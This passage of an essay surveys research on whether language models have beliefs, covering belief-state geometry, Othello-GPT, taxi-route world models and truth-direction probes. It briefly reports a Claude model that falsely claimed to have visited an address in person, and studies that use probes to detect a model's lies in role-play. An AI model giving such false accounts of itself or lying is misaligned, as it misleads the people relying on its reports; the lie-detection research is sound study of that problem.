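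Their other comparison, with evolution, is therefore closer. Natural selection favours whatever spreads an organism's genes, not true beliefs for their own sake. But people do believe many true things, partly because false beliefs can be fatal. The philosopher W. V. Quine remarked that creatures who keep drawing the wrong conclusions tend to die before reproducing.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, joke that if models are just next-token predictors, then people are "just next-child producers". *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* limits a model's beliefs to correlations between tokens. The same reasoning would limit a person's beliefs to how to have descendants. Scott Alexander points out in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that a monk uses a brain shaped by evolution for reproduction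 when he takes a vow of celibacy.

Alexander also draws on predictive coding, the neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting what it will sense next and correcting its errors. If the theory is right, people are predictors at one level and still have beliefs. However, a person's senses respond directly to the world, while a model trained on text learns about the world from what people have written. Hussain and colleagues grant that our ancestors' environment may have been richer than online text, and that competition for resources may have mattered too. But they add that people with aims wrote most of that text, so a model could predict it better by representing those aims.

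The comparison with evolution shows that we can't reliably infer a system's mechanism from its objective. It doesn't show that models have beliefs, and Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that forming beliefs doesn't always help. Suppose 95% of the berries on an island are safe. An animal that eats every berry chooses correctly 95% of the time, so it does better than one that judges each berry by its colour and is right 90% of the time. Likewise, tracking the truth won't help a model complete a nursery rhyme. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

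Grzankowski, Downes and Forber compare the claim that a language model is "just a next-token predictor" to the gene's-eye view of evolution, which George Williams proposed and Richard Dawkins popularised. On this view, natural selection acts only on genes. But some genes spread extra copies of themselves even when this harms the organism, and to understand them biologists have to consider both selection among genes and selection for a genome that works as a whole. Similarly, a model writes a paragraph one token at a time, but it can do this well only because it has learned how tokens fit together over long stretches of text.

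This is a good reason to want higher-level explanations, though not necessarily ones that involve beliefs. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber say that a model learns a network of associations among tokens, with "syntactic and (possibly) semantic structure". Someone who thinks models work entirely by association could agree with much of that.

### Whether later training makes a difference

Most models that people use have also had post-training, and Grzankowski, Downes and Forber argue that this changes the models' function. They contrast Play-Doh, a wallpaper cleaner that became a toy, with WD-40, which was developed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but Grzankowski, Downes and Forber think its function is still just to displace water, because there is little evidence that the company has altered the formula for lubrication. On their view, a thing's function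 changes only if someone adapts it to the new use. By this test, a base model that answers questions only because of a hidden prompt is like WD-40, and an assistant that developers have trained to answer them is like Play-Doh.

Shanahan takes the contrary view that fine-tuning only slightly skews a model of human text. As an example, he imagines a controversial politician called Boris Frump. Given the words "Boris Frump is a", a base model might be equally likely to continue with a compliment or a crude insult. After training on the ratings of people who prefer neutral answers, it might write "a well-known politician". Shanahan adds that ordinary text prediction could produce an equivalent model if the training data contained enough text of the kind raters like.

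Suppose two companies produce identical networks, one by training on ratings and the other by training on extra text. According to the change-of-function argument, only the first network may have acquired the function of answering questions. But the two networks have the same activations and behavior, so it would be odd to say that only one of them believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda. (Philosophers who think that what a state represents depends on its history might disagree.) The argument is a good reply to the claim that developers train models *only* to predict text, but we can't tell from a change of function whether a model has beliefs.

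Reinforcement learning on tasks departs further from text prediction, because the reward depends on whether the final answer is right. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) distinguishes checking whether an answer is right from checking whether two texts are the same.

The earlier example of a hundred texts shows the difference. If eighty of them name Burundi and twenty name Tanzania, text prediction pushes the probability of "Burundi" towards 0.80. If the model instead gets a reward of 1 for "Burundi" and 0 for "Tanzania", its expected reward equals the probability of "Burundi", so the reward is highest when that probability is 1. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting probabilities makes the best probability slightly lower. If the penalty is half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, the best probability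 is about 0.97.

The frequencies in the text no longer explain why the model gives "Burundi" such a high probability. The explanation has to include the fact that Burundi is the correct answer, or at least the one in the developers' answer key. Training on text doesn't rule out that a model tracks the truth, but training on correct answers doesn't guarantee it either, since the model might just memorise the key.

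The effects of text prediction can also outlast later training. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1, which OpenAI had optimised for reasoning. It did better than earlier models, but it was still more accurate on more probable examples and tasks, and used fewer reasoning tokens on them.

### Why models talk about inner states

The debunker has a stronger argument about what models say about themselves. Models learn from a vast amount of text in which people describe their thoughts and feelings, so we should expect them to write sentences such as "I feel sad today" whether or not they feel anything. Shevlin calls this the causal redundancy argument. Unlike the architectural version, which compares two descriptions of a system at one time, it concerns how the system came to produce the words. If training fully explains the words,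 it would be a strange coincidence for the model to have a real feeling that matched them.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the two explanations plausibly compete here. Keeling and Street are suspicious of models' reports of their own credences for a similar reason, since training teaches models to mimic people. Some of models' reports about themselves are plainly false. When Anthropic had a version of Claude run a vending-machine business in its offices, the model claimed to have visited an address in person and offered to make deliveries in "a blue blazer and a red tie". The model presumably wrote these things because a human shopkeeper might write them.

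People write that Burundi is south of Rwanda largely because it is, so a model that learns from their writing gets information about Burundi indirectly. When people write that they are sad, it is usually because they are sad themselves, which gives the model no information about any sadness of its own. This difference counts against a debunker who argues that a belief about Burundi is as redundant as a feeling of sadness because the model learned from what people wrote about both.

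If Bob has never been to central Africa, his reading explains why he answers "Burundi", because it gave him a belief. Training might explain a model's answer in the same way. By contrast, reading about toothache can teach someone to describe one very well without giving them one.

The sentence "I believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda" is partly about geography and partly about the speaker. When a language model produces it, the words "I believe" are weak evidence of the model's state of mind, because they are so common in human writing. However, the philosopher Gareth Evans observed that people usually find out whether they believe something by considering the thing itself. Someone who wonders whether she believes there will be a war thinks about world politics rather than her own mind. A model might likewise answer a question about its beliefs by using what it has learned about Burundi.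 Its report could then be accurate, but it would be no better as evidence than answering "Burundi" when asked which country is south of Rwanda.

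## What a system must represent in order to predict text well

What a language model has to track depends on what produced the text. For very simple sources, we can calculate exactly what a perfect predictor needs to track, and researchers have trained small networks on such sources to see whether they track it.

### Guessing the weather from umbrellas

Suppose a diarist writes one token a day, either "umbrella" or "no umbrella". Each day is rainy or dry, and the next day's weather is the same with probability 0.8. She writes "umbrella" with probability 0.9 on a rainy day and 0.2 on a dry one. Her diary is the output of a hidden Markov process. Such a process has states that the reader can't see, here rainy and dry, and the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state.

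A reader who starts by thinking rain and dry weather equally likely can use Bayes's rule to work out the probability of rain from the entries. If the first entry is "umbrella", the probability of a rainy day with that entry is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, and of a dry day with that entry 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. The probability that it rained is therefore 0.45/0.55, or 0.818. The weather may change by the next day, so the probability of rain then is 0.818 × 0.8 + 0.182 × 0.2, or 0.691. The probability of another "umbrella" is 0.691 × 0.9 + 0.309 × 0.2, or 0.684.

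| Diary so far | Rain on the latest day | Rain on the next day | "Umbrella" on the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella | 0.818 | 0.691 | 0.684 |
| no umbrella | 0.111 | 0.267 | 0.387 |
| umbrella, no umbrella | 0.218 | 0.331 | 0.432 |
| no umbrella, umbrella | 0.621 | 0.572 | 0.601 |

The last two diaries contain the same tokens, but the forecasts differ because the weather may have changed since the earlier entry. Once the reader has the probability of rain on the next day, nothing else in the diary would improve her forecasts. That distribution (0.691 for rain and 0.309 for dry weather, after one "umbrella") is her predictive belief state.

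Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give a formula for the update in any such process. Let η be the row of probabilities for the hidden states before a token appears, and let *T* be the table for that token. The entry in row *i* and column *j* of *T* is the probability that a source in state *i* produces the token and moves to state *j*. The new belief state is η*T* divided by the sum of its entries, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. For "umbrella", the rows of *T* are (0.72, 0.18) for rain and (0.04, 0.16) for dry weather. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), η*T* is (0.38, 0.17), and dividing by 0.55 gives 0.691 and 0.309 again.

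Training favours a network that does something like this, even though nobody tells it that there is any weather. A predictor that ignored the past would give "umbrella" a probability of 0.55 every day, for an average loss of 0.688. Using just the previous entry lowers the loss to 0.644. To achieve this, the network has to learn how the source works in general, for instance that rain tends to last, which it can store in its parameters. It also has to work out afresh from each text what the source is doing now.

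### Why predicting one token is not enough

In the diary, the probability of "umbrella" is always 0.2 plus 0.7 times the probability of rain, so anyone who can predict the next token perfectly has the whole belief state. That isn't true of every source. Shai and colleagues describe one that repeatedly produces a 0, a 1 and then a random digit. If a reader starts at an unknown point and sees "01", the random digit must come next. After "10", the next digit could be either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases, 0 and 1 are equally likely, so a network that had to predict only the next digit could treat the two cases as the same.

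The difference matters one step later. If the next digit is 0, the first reader has seen "010" and knows that another 0 follows, while the second has seen "100" and knows that a 1 follows. A network that had merged the two cases could not determine which digit follows. Predicting well all the way through a text therefore requires the full belief state.

Even this argument holds strictly only for a network that keeps a running summary of earlier tokens and can't look back at them. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which can look back, and Shai and colleagues admit that the implication is much less obvious for transformers.

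Real models also predict imperfectly. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that if a model always allows exactly the legal next tokens, it also allows exactly the legal sequences. But a model can be nearly right about the next token without representing the state at all. Their example is a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is rarely full until near the end.

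### A fractal inside a transformer

Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether training produces belief states. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on text from a process with three hidden states and three tokens. A belief state for this process is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The corners stand for certainty and the centre for complete ignorance. Plotting the point for every possible text gives a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller and smaller copies of itself. Shai and colleagues could calculate this pattern before looking inside the network.

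They then recorded 64 activations for each text and used linear regression, about the simplest kind of probe, to convert them into three probabilities. The resulting points closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the probe on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which text, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the shape didn't come from the probe alone.

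Shai and colleagues used a second process to test whether a network keeps distinctions that it doesn't need to predict the next token. The process produces two random digits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched differences in next-token probabilities much less closely (*R*² = 0.31). The network was therefore keeping information that would only be useful for predicting later tokens. No single layer held all of this information, so the researchers had to combine the activations from every layer to recover the belief states.

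These results show that the network holds the information in a simple form. Prediction alone doesn't guarantee this, since somebody has built a transformer by hand that predicts the second process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. But Shai and colleagues didn't show how the network updates its belief states. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues address this in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. They adjust the equations for optimal prediction to account for the limits of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer uses information from earlier tokens. The adjusted equations predict in detail both which tokens the network attends to and the patterns in its activations.

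### Looking for hidden states in ordinary text

Natural language is a much harder case. Shai and colleagues used at most five hidden states and three tokens, and they point out that a full belief state for real text would need more dimensions than a network has. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes one way to use fewer dimensions, by representing independent parts of the source separately. If a text depends on five unrelated things, each with three possible values, a distribution over all 243 combinations takes 242 numbers, while five separate distributions take only ten in total.

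Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tested a middle case by hiding a known process in ordinary-looking prose. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. At each token, the active direction had a 0.05 probability of moving to one of its two neighbours on a ring, and otherwise stayed the same. Jerpelea then trained a small model from scratch on about 100 million tokens of this text and probed it for the active direction. The probe identified the direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of how the text was made.

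The probe's *R*² against the ideal observer's probabilities was 0.49. A control model trained on text where the direction jumped at random, instead of moving round the ring, scored 0.41. Most of the 0.49 therefore reflects the ability to recognise eight slightly different kinds of text rather than belief updating. Only the remaining 0.08 can be attributed to learning how the hidden state moves.

There is less evidence from models trained on text that people wrote. Jerpelea mentions an experiment that uses lists of random numbers, which are not typical text. A language model reads numbers drawn from a bell curve, tracks their average and spread, and updates its estimates when they change. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that the model represents these estimates along curved surfaces in its activations.

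Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that behave like probabilities over three or more alternatives, and found 13 candidates. In five of them, the combination of features predicted the next token better than any single feature did, as expected if the group represents a mixture of possibilities. According to the paper's text, none of three randomly assembled groups passed this test, but according to a caption, one did.

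Changing the activations gave a clear enough result for only one of the five groups. Even for that group, the model's text changed in the intended way 42% of the time, compared with 36% for the best random group. The group seemed to track whether a passage was in the first, second or third person. Levinson calls his evidence preliminary. If he is right about this group, the model is tracking a feature of the writing.

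### The board inside Othello-GPT

Board games make a cleaner test because the moves so far determine the position exactly, so the perfect predictor's belief state puts all its probability on one board. In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps. A single move can therefore change many squares and which moves are legal next.

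*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on lists of Othello moves. It received no picture of the board or statement of the rules, but it learned to continue games with legal moves. The researchers trained probes that could read the state of each square from the model's activations. When they edited the activations to match a different board from the one produced by the moves in its input, the model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the new board.

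The original probes worked well only if they were non-linear, which raised the worry that they might be computing part of the board state themselves instead of reading it from the model. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that Othello-GPT represents a disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. With discs labeled this way, linear probes could read the board, and the researchers could control the model's moves by adding and subtracting directions in its activations. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, looked for board representations in seven language models and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

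So training on next-token prediction can produce a state that the network uses and that tracks something the text never describes. This is a serious problem for the view that a predictor of tokens can represent only which tokens go together. But it doesn't show that such training always produces a coherent state. Vafa and colleagues tested two of the original Othello models by taking different openings that lead to the same board and checking whether each model allowed the same continuations after both. The model trained on synthetic games passed 98% of the time, and the one trained on championship games passed 0%.

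When they replaced 10% of each model's moves with random legal ones, the first model still produced a fully legal game 97% of the time, but the second did so only 5% of the time. Strong players avoid most legal moves, so a model can predict their games without learning what would happen after an unusual one.

### A taxi driver with a bad map, or a good one

The best-known evidence against coherent world models comes from the same paper. Vafa and colleagues turned taxi journeys in Manhattan into sequences with a start, a destination and turns such as "north" and "east". They trained transformers to predict the next turn, using either efficient routes or random ones through the real network of 4,580 intersections. The models did well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal turns, and a probe could identify the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

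But the models often treated two routes to the same place as if they led to different places. On a test of whether a model accepts the same continuations after both routes, the model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the second model's journeys, it contained impossible streets and flyovers that don't exist. The problem also appeared when the researchers forced detours. The shortest-route model completed 99% of its journeys legally without detours, but only 66% when they replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, and 6% when they replaced 10%.

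Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied the activations of the model trained on random wanderings and reached a different conclusion. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from the activations with at least 90% accuracy, and they found evidence that the model also represents which streets connect them. They then changed the represented position from one intersection to another that was also next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model's next turn was correct for the new intersection, which never happened without the edit. The model also has what they call a goal compass, which represents the direction of the destination. Without it, the model still makes legal turns but struggles to reach distant places.

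Beckmann and colleagues argue that this model represents the map well but sometimes misidentifies its current intersection. The representations of thousands of intersections overlap, and on long journeys the signal for the current one can become weaker than the signal for another. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at the other intersection but illegal at the current one. When they strengthened the correct signal, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score for treating equivalent routes alike rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The second score is still well below 1, so a weak signal is probably not the whole explanation.

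These failures matter to a representationalist because Harding requires that a representation can be wrong. Here a mistaken representation of the taxi's position explains a wrong turn, much as a lost driver's false belief about where he is would explain his. This defence doesn't extend to the other models. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections that accurately in the model trained on shortest routes, and 17.1% in one trained on slightly varied routes. Vafa and colleagues seem to be right that those two models predict turns without anything like a reliable map.

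They also tested general language models on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues allowed only one seating. But when two different sets of clues allowed exactly the same arrangements, it gave consistent answers about what could follow only 21% of the time. GPT-4 is an old model, but its results show that a model can solve a problem without keeping a consistent record of the possibilities along the way.

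### Orbits without Newton

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the hidden source is a solar system. The researchers trained a transformer on 20 billion tokens of planetary positions, and it predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly (*R*² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers searched for a formula that fitted the model's force predictions and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass and didn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

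Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the trouble to the vocabulary, which divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. They gave their networks continuous coordinates instead and added some noise during training. When a network could see 100 past positions, its activations encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, with an *R*² of about 0.998, and the force less well, at about 0.9. When it could see only the last two positions, its activations encoded the force better, at about 0.999, than the ellipse, at about 0.9.

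The network with a long memory predicted orbits roughly as Johannes Kepler did, by fitting an ellipse and continuing along it. It predicted better than the network with a short memory, so nothing in its training favoured finding Newton's law. This is a reason not to assume that a good predictor has discovered why things happen. But it is a weaker objection to belief than it may seem, because Kepler had many beliefs about planets without knowing Newton's law.

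### The weather or the diarist

Even if a network tracks a hidden state, its predictions may not show what that state is about. The calculation about the diary doesn't depend on rain. Suppose the diarist never looks outside, but is anxious on some days and calm on others, and carries an umbrella when she is anxious. If her moods persist with probability 0.8 and the other probabilities are unchanged, the reader's belief state is still 0.691 and 0.309. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden processes can produce the same text. A perfect predictor has to distinguish only what makes a difference to later tokens, regardless of what process produces them.

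On a causal theory of content, the state is about rain if rain led the diarist to write "umbrella", so two identical networks could represent different things if their training texts had different causes. A philosopher who thinks structure is enough might say that both represent the same two-state pattern and neither represents rain in particular.

Even a state that is about the world through the text may not be a belief. In the earlier example, twenty of the hundred texts about Rwanda wrongly name Tanzania as its southern neighbour. Suppose careless writers wrote those twenty texts and no others, and that a careless writer gets some earlier fact wrong with probability 0.6, and a careful one with probability 0.05. Finding that earlier mistake in a text raises the probability that its writer is careless from 0.20 to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.04), or 0.75. The best prediction for "Tanzania" also rises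 to 0.75.

The predictor has learned something about the writer, while the geography is unchanged. A geographer could make the same prediction and still be certain that Burundi is to the south. So if a language model has a belief about Burundi, it should have some state that stays the same while its estimate of the writer changes. The model would presumably store a lasting belief about geography in its parameters, as in the diary example it would store the fact that rain tends to last, and activate it when the subject came up. By contrast, a predictive belief state changes with almost every token.

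Fiction raises a similar difficulty. In *Stories in Space* (2026), researchers ask a model about the mood of a story after each sentence. Its answers become less happy when the hero falls into a hole and happier again when he rescues the creatures trapped there. A model that follows the story is tracking events that never happened, and a reader can do the same without believing they did. To have beliefs, a model would also need to treat some of what it represents as true, and researchers have looked for signs of that separately.

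Beliefs also guide actions, not only predictions. Somebody who thinks it will rain may take an umbrella or move a picnic. The reader of the diary could act on her 0.691 in either of these ways, but a network that only outputs the diary's next token can't. Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board to list legal moves, not to choose winning ones. The taxi model does a little more with its representation of position, using it both to find legal turns and to head for its destination.

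In later experiments, Vafa and colleagues trained Othello models further on small sets of examples for new tasks, where the right answer depended only on the board. If a model could use its representation of the board for any purpose, it should have treated two games the same way if they reached the same position. The transformer did this no better than an identical network that had never seen a game. When they trained a model to report the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still reported a board with the same legal moves as the real one. Likewise, Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model represents intersections in similar ways if they allow the same turns. Both cases show the effect of training on prediction, because the models represent most sharply the differences that affect the next token.

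A functionalist would count such a state as a belief only to a small degree, because it has very few uses. A coding agent's record of where a bug is might have many more, if the agent uses that same record to decide which file to open, choose a test and explain the problem to the user. We can't determine from the mathematics of prediction whether an agent has such a record, because rewards for working code may have shaped the agent as much as learning to predict text did.

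## Whether models represent truth and use the representation

Since 2022, researchers have trained probes to tell whether the sentence a network has just read is true, mostly using plain factual sentences.

### The first truth probes

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gave a reason to expect such probes to work. A text that states that the sun orbits the Earth may well go on to explain that people used to think so, while one that states that the Earth orbits the sun is more likely to move on to the other planets. So a network can predict later text better if something in it represents which statement is false.

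A model can represent a statement as false and still write it, because it produces one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones. After "Pluto is the", the word "smallest" is quite likely, since Pluto used to be classified as the smallest planet. But few true sentences begin with "Pluto is the smallest", and GPT-4 went on to write the false sentence "Pluto is the smallest dwarf planet in our solar system".

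Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science, roughly half of them false. They ran each sentence through OPT-6.7B, a model from Facebook, and recorded the 4,096 activations in one layer. Then they trained a small neural network on five of the subjects to tell from these activations whether a sentence was true, and tested it on the sixth. Using the best layer, the network was right 71% of the time on average, 81% on cities but only 61% on animals. With the newer Llama 2, the average was 83%.

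OPT's own answers were much less accurate. When Azaria and Mitchell showed it a few labelled examples and asked whether the next sentence was true, it was right only 54% of the time. Its activations evidently contained information that its answers barely reflected.

### A probe trained without answers

A probe trained on labelled sentences can learn only from questions that people have already answered. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already proposed a way to do without the labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It has four steps:

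1. Write out each yes–no question with both answers, for example "Is Burundi south of Rwanda? Yes" and "Is Burundi south of Rwanda? No".
2. Record the network's activations for each version.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't just detect which word is there.
4. Train a probe to turn the activations into two probabilities, *p*⁺ that the "Yes" version is true and *p*⁻ that the "No" version is true.

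The training minimises this loss, averaged over all the questions:

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term penalises a probe whose two probabilities don't add up to 1. A probe could reduce that term to zero by assigning 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. The loss is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.13 for 0.9 and 0.8.

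The loss is also 0.01 if the probe gives 0.1 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No", which is the wrong answer about Burundi. The method doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe in whichever direction made it more accurate, so even a useless probe would get at least 50%. The probe's outputs also aren't the model's credences. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, changing the outputs from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01 always lowers the loss, however unsure the model may be.

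Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions, including whether a film review was favourable. They left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on much of the test material. For the other five, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on labels.

Their most suggestive experiment used misleading prompts. They put several wrongly answered questions before the real one, since a model that imitates text should then tend to answer wrongly too. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is what we would expect if the model still represented the right answer while its output copied the mistakes in the prompt. But the prompts had little effect on most of the other models, so we can learn little about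 them from this experiment.

### The trouble with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tried both methods on LLaMA 30B, a larger model from Meta, and added negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe trained on labelled sentences from the other subjects scored 0.83 on scientific facts but 0.41 on their negations, which is worse than guessing. After they added the facts themselves and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data, the new probes still scored only 0.53 to 0.60 on the negated facts, depending on the layer.

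The unsupervised probes did no better. Their losses were very low, between 0.003 and 0.013, but their accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%. In the last layer, they gave an average probability of 0.97 to sentences without a negation and 0.04 to sentences with one. A probe that detects the word "not" achieves an almost perfect loss, since exactly one sentence in each pair contains it. Subtracting the averages should have prevented this, but these probes had a hidden layer and could pick up differences that the subtraction leaves behind. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a more general weakness of the subtraction. It is meant to remove the most prominent difference between the two sentences, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge.

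Levinstein and Herrmann doubted that better data would be enough. If every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a program can sort the photographs by the ground, and it will then label a cow on a beach a camel. Many properties coincide with truth, as grass does with cows in those photographs. The table shows four from their list and what it would take to rule each one out.

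| What a probe might detect instead of truth | What would separate it from truth | Can researchers supply examples? |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence is true and contains no negation | True sentences containing "not" | Easily |
| It is commonly believed | Popular misconceptions | Yes, where experts have settled the matter |
| It is true and easily verified online | Truths that are hard to look up | Seldom, because the researchers have to verify them too |
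| Scientists accept it | False claims that scientists now accept | No, because nobody knows which claims those are |

Coherence can't exclude these properties either. "It is true and commonly believed" and "it is false or not commonly believed" are exact opposites, so their probabilities add up to 1, just as those of "true" and "false" do.

### Directions that survive negation

Two replies followed, both using linear probes. If we treat a network's activations for a sentence as coordinates, each sentence is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A truth direction is a direction in that space along which true sentences lie further than false ones.

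In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used only short, uncontroversial sentences and trained probes on statements together with their opposites. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The smaller 7-billion-parameter model grouped the comparisons by superficial features such as the presence of "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false sentences separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", while in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in the same direction.

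Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes were just detecting likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, though it makes the sentence false. Truth and probability were negatively correlated across their negated sentences about cities (−0.63) and Spanish translations (−0.89). A probe trained to recognise likely text did worse than chance on sentences of this kind, so the truth probes must have been using something other than the text's probability.

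Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why the earlier probes had failed on negation. They found that two directions account for most of the difference between true and false sentences. The general direction, **G**, points from false to true for every sentence. The polarity direction, **P**, points from false to true for ordinary sentences but from true to false for negated ones. Apart from an average for the topic, the activations for a sentence are roughly

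*t***G** + *tn***P**

where *t* is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and *n* is 1 for an ordinary sentence and −1 for a negated one. A probe trained only on ordinary sentences can't distinguish the two directions, so it learns their sum, **G** + **P**. The table shows what happens in a made-up network with two activations, where **G** is (1, 0) and **P** is (0, 2).

| Sentence | Activations | Score along **G** + **P** | Score along **G** |
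|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi is south of Rwanda. (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Uganda is south of Rwanda. (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Uganda is not south of Rwanda. (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Burundi is not south of Rwanda. (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe trained on ordinary sentences gets both negated sentences wrong. In general, its score for a true negated sentence is the squared length of **G** minus the squared length of **P**, so it labels true negated sentences false and false ones true whenever **P** is longer than **G**. This would explain an accuracy below 50%.

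Bürger and colleagues classified sentences on unfamiliar topics as true or false with 94% accuracy after separating the two directions. They found the same structure in four models, including a base model, so assistant training isn't needed to produce it. They also had Llama 3 8B play roles, such as an estate agent selling a termite-ridden house, and sorted its replies by hand. Their probe distinguished 49 clear lies from 55 clearly truthful replies with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe.

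### Changing the model's answers

These results show that researchers can read truth from the activations. To test whether the model uses the same information, Marks and Tegmark located it and then changed it. To locate it, they ran a model on "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and then on "The city of Chicago is in Canada", copying activations from the first run into the second. Copying the activations around the final full stop made the model more inclined to call the Chicago sentence true.

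They then took a truth direction, added it to the activations at the end of false statements about Spanish words, and asked the model to label each statement TRUE or FALSE. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. A direction they had found from sentences about cities had an effect of 0.85 on the 13-billion-parameter model. The effect was 0.97 when they subtracted the direction from true statements to make them seem false.

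A direction learned from city sentences changed answers about Spanish vocabulary, which is good evidence that the model uses something common to both. But fitting a probe to the same city sentences with logistic regression, a standard method, gave a direction whose two effects were only 0.33 and 0.52, although the probe classified the Spanish sentences about as accurately.

However, a direction for likely text, unrelated to facts, produced effects of 0.70 and 0.54. Truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 for these Spanish sentences, so the model may have relied partly on likelihood when it labelled them. Repeating the intervention on negated sentences, where the correlation is strongly negative, would better test whether the model uses truth.

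### Harder questions

Work since 2025 has given less support to the idea that models represent truth along a single direction. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models, focusing on Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how often a probe ranks a true sentence above a false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means the probe always ranks the false sentence higher.

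A probe trained on simple sentences about cities was almost perfect on them from layer 4 onwards. On their negations, it scored about 0 in layers 4 to 10 and did well only from the middle layers onwards. The polarity direction dominates in the early layers, and the general direction dominates in the later ones. They are about equally strong at layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues looked, so the pair of directions they found seems to be a stage in the network's processing. The failures Levinstein and Herrmann reported are harder to explain this way, because they used layers near the end of a different model.

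Probes generalized less well on counting tasks. One task used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Similarly, a probe trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two, yet it averaged 0.96 on simple statements about cities. These probes detect something that easy sums and easy geography statements share but that is mostly absent from harder questions.

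These failures may not be evidence that the models lack beliefs, because Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer the harder questions themselves. Most people can't tell at a glance whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, and until they work it out, they have no belief about it to detect.

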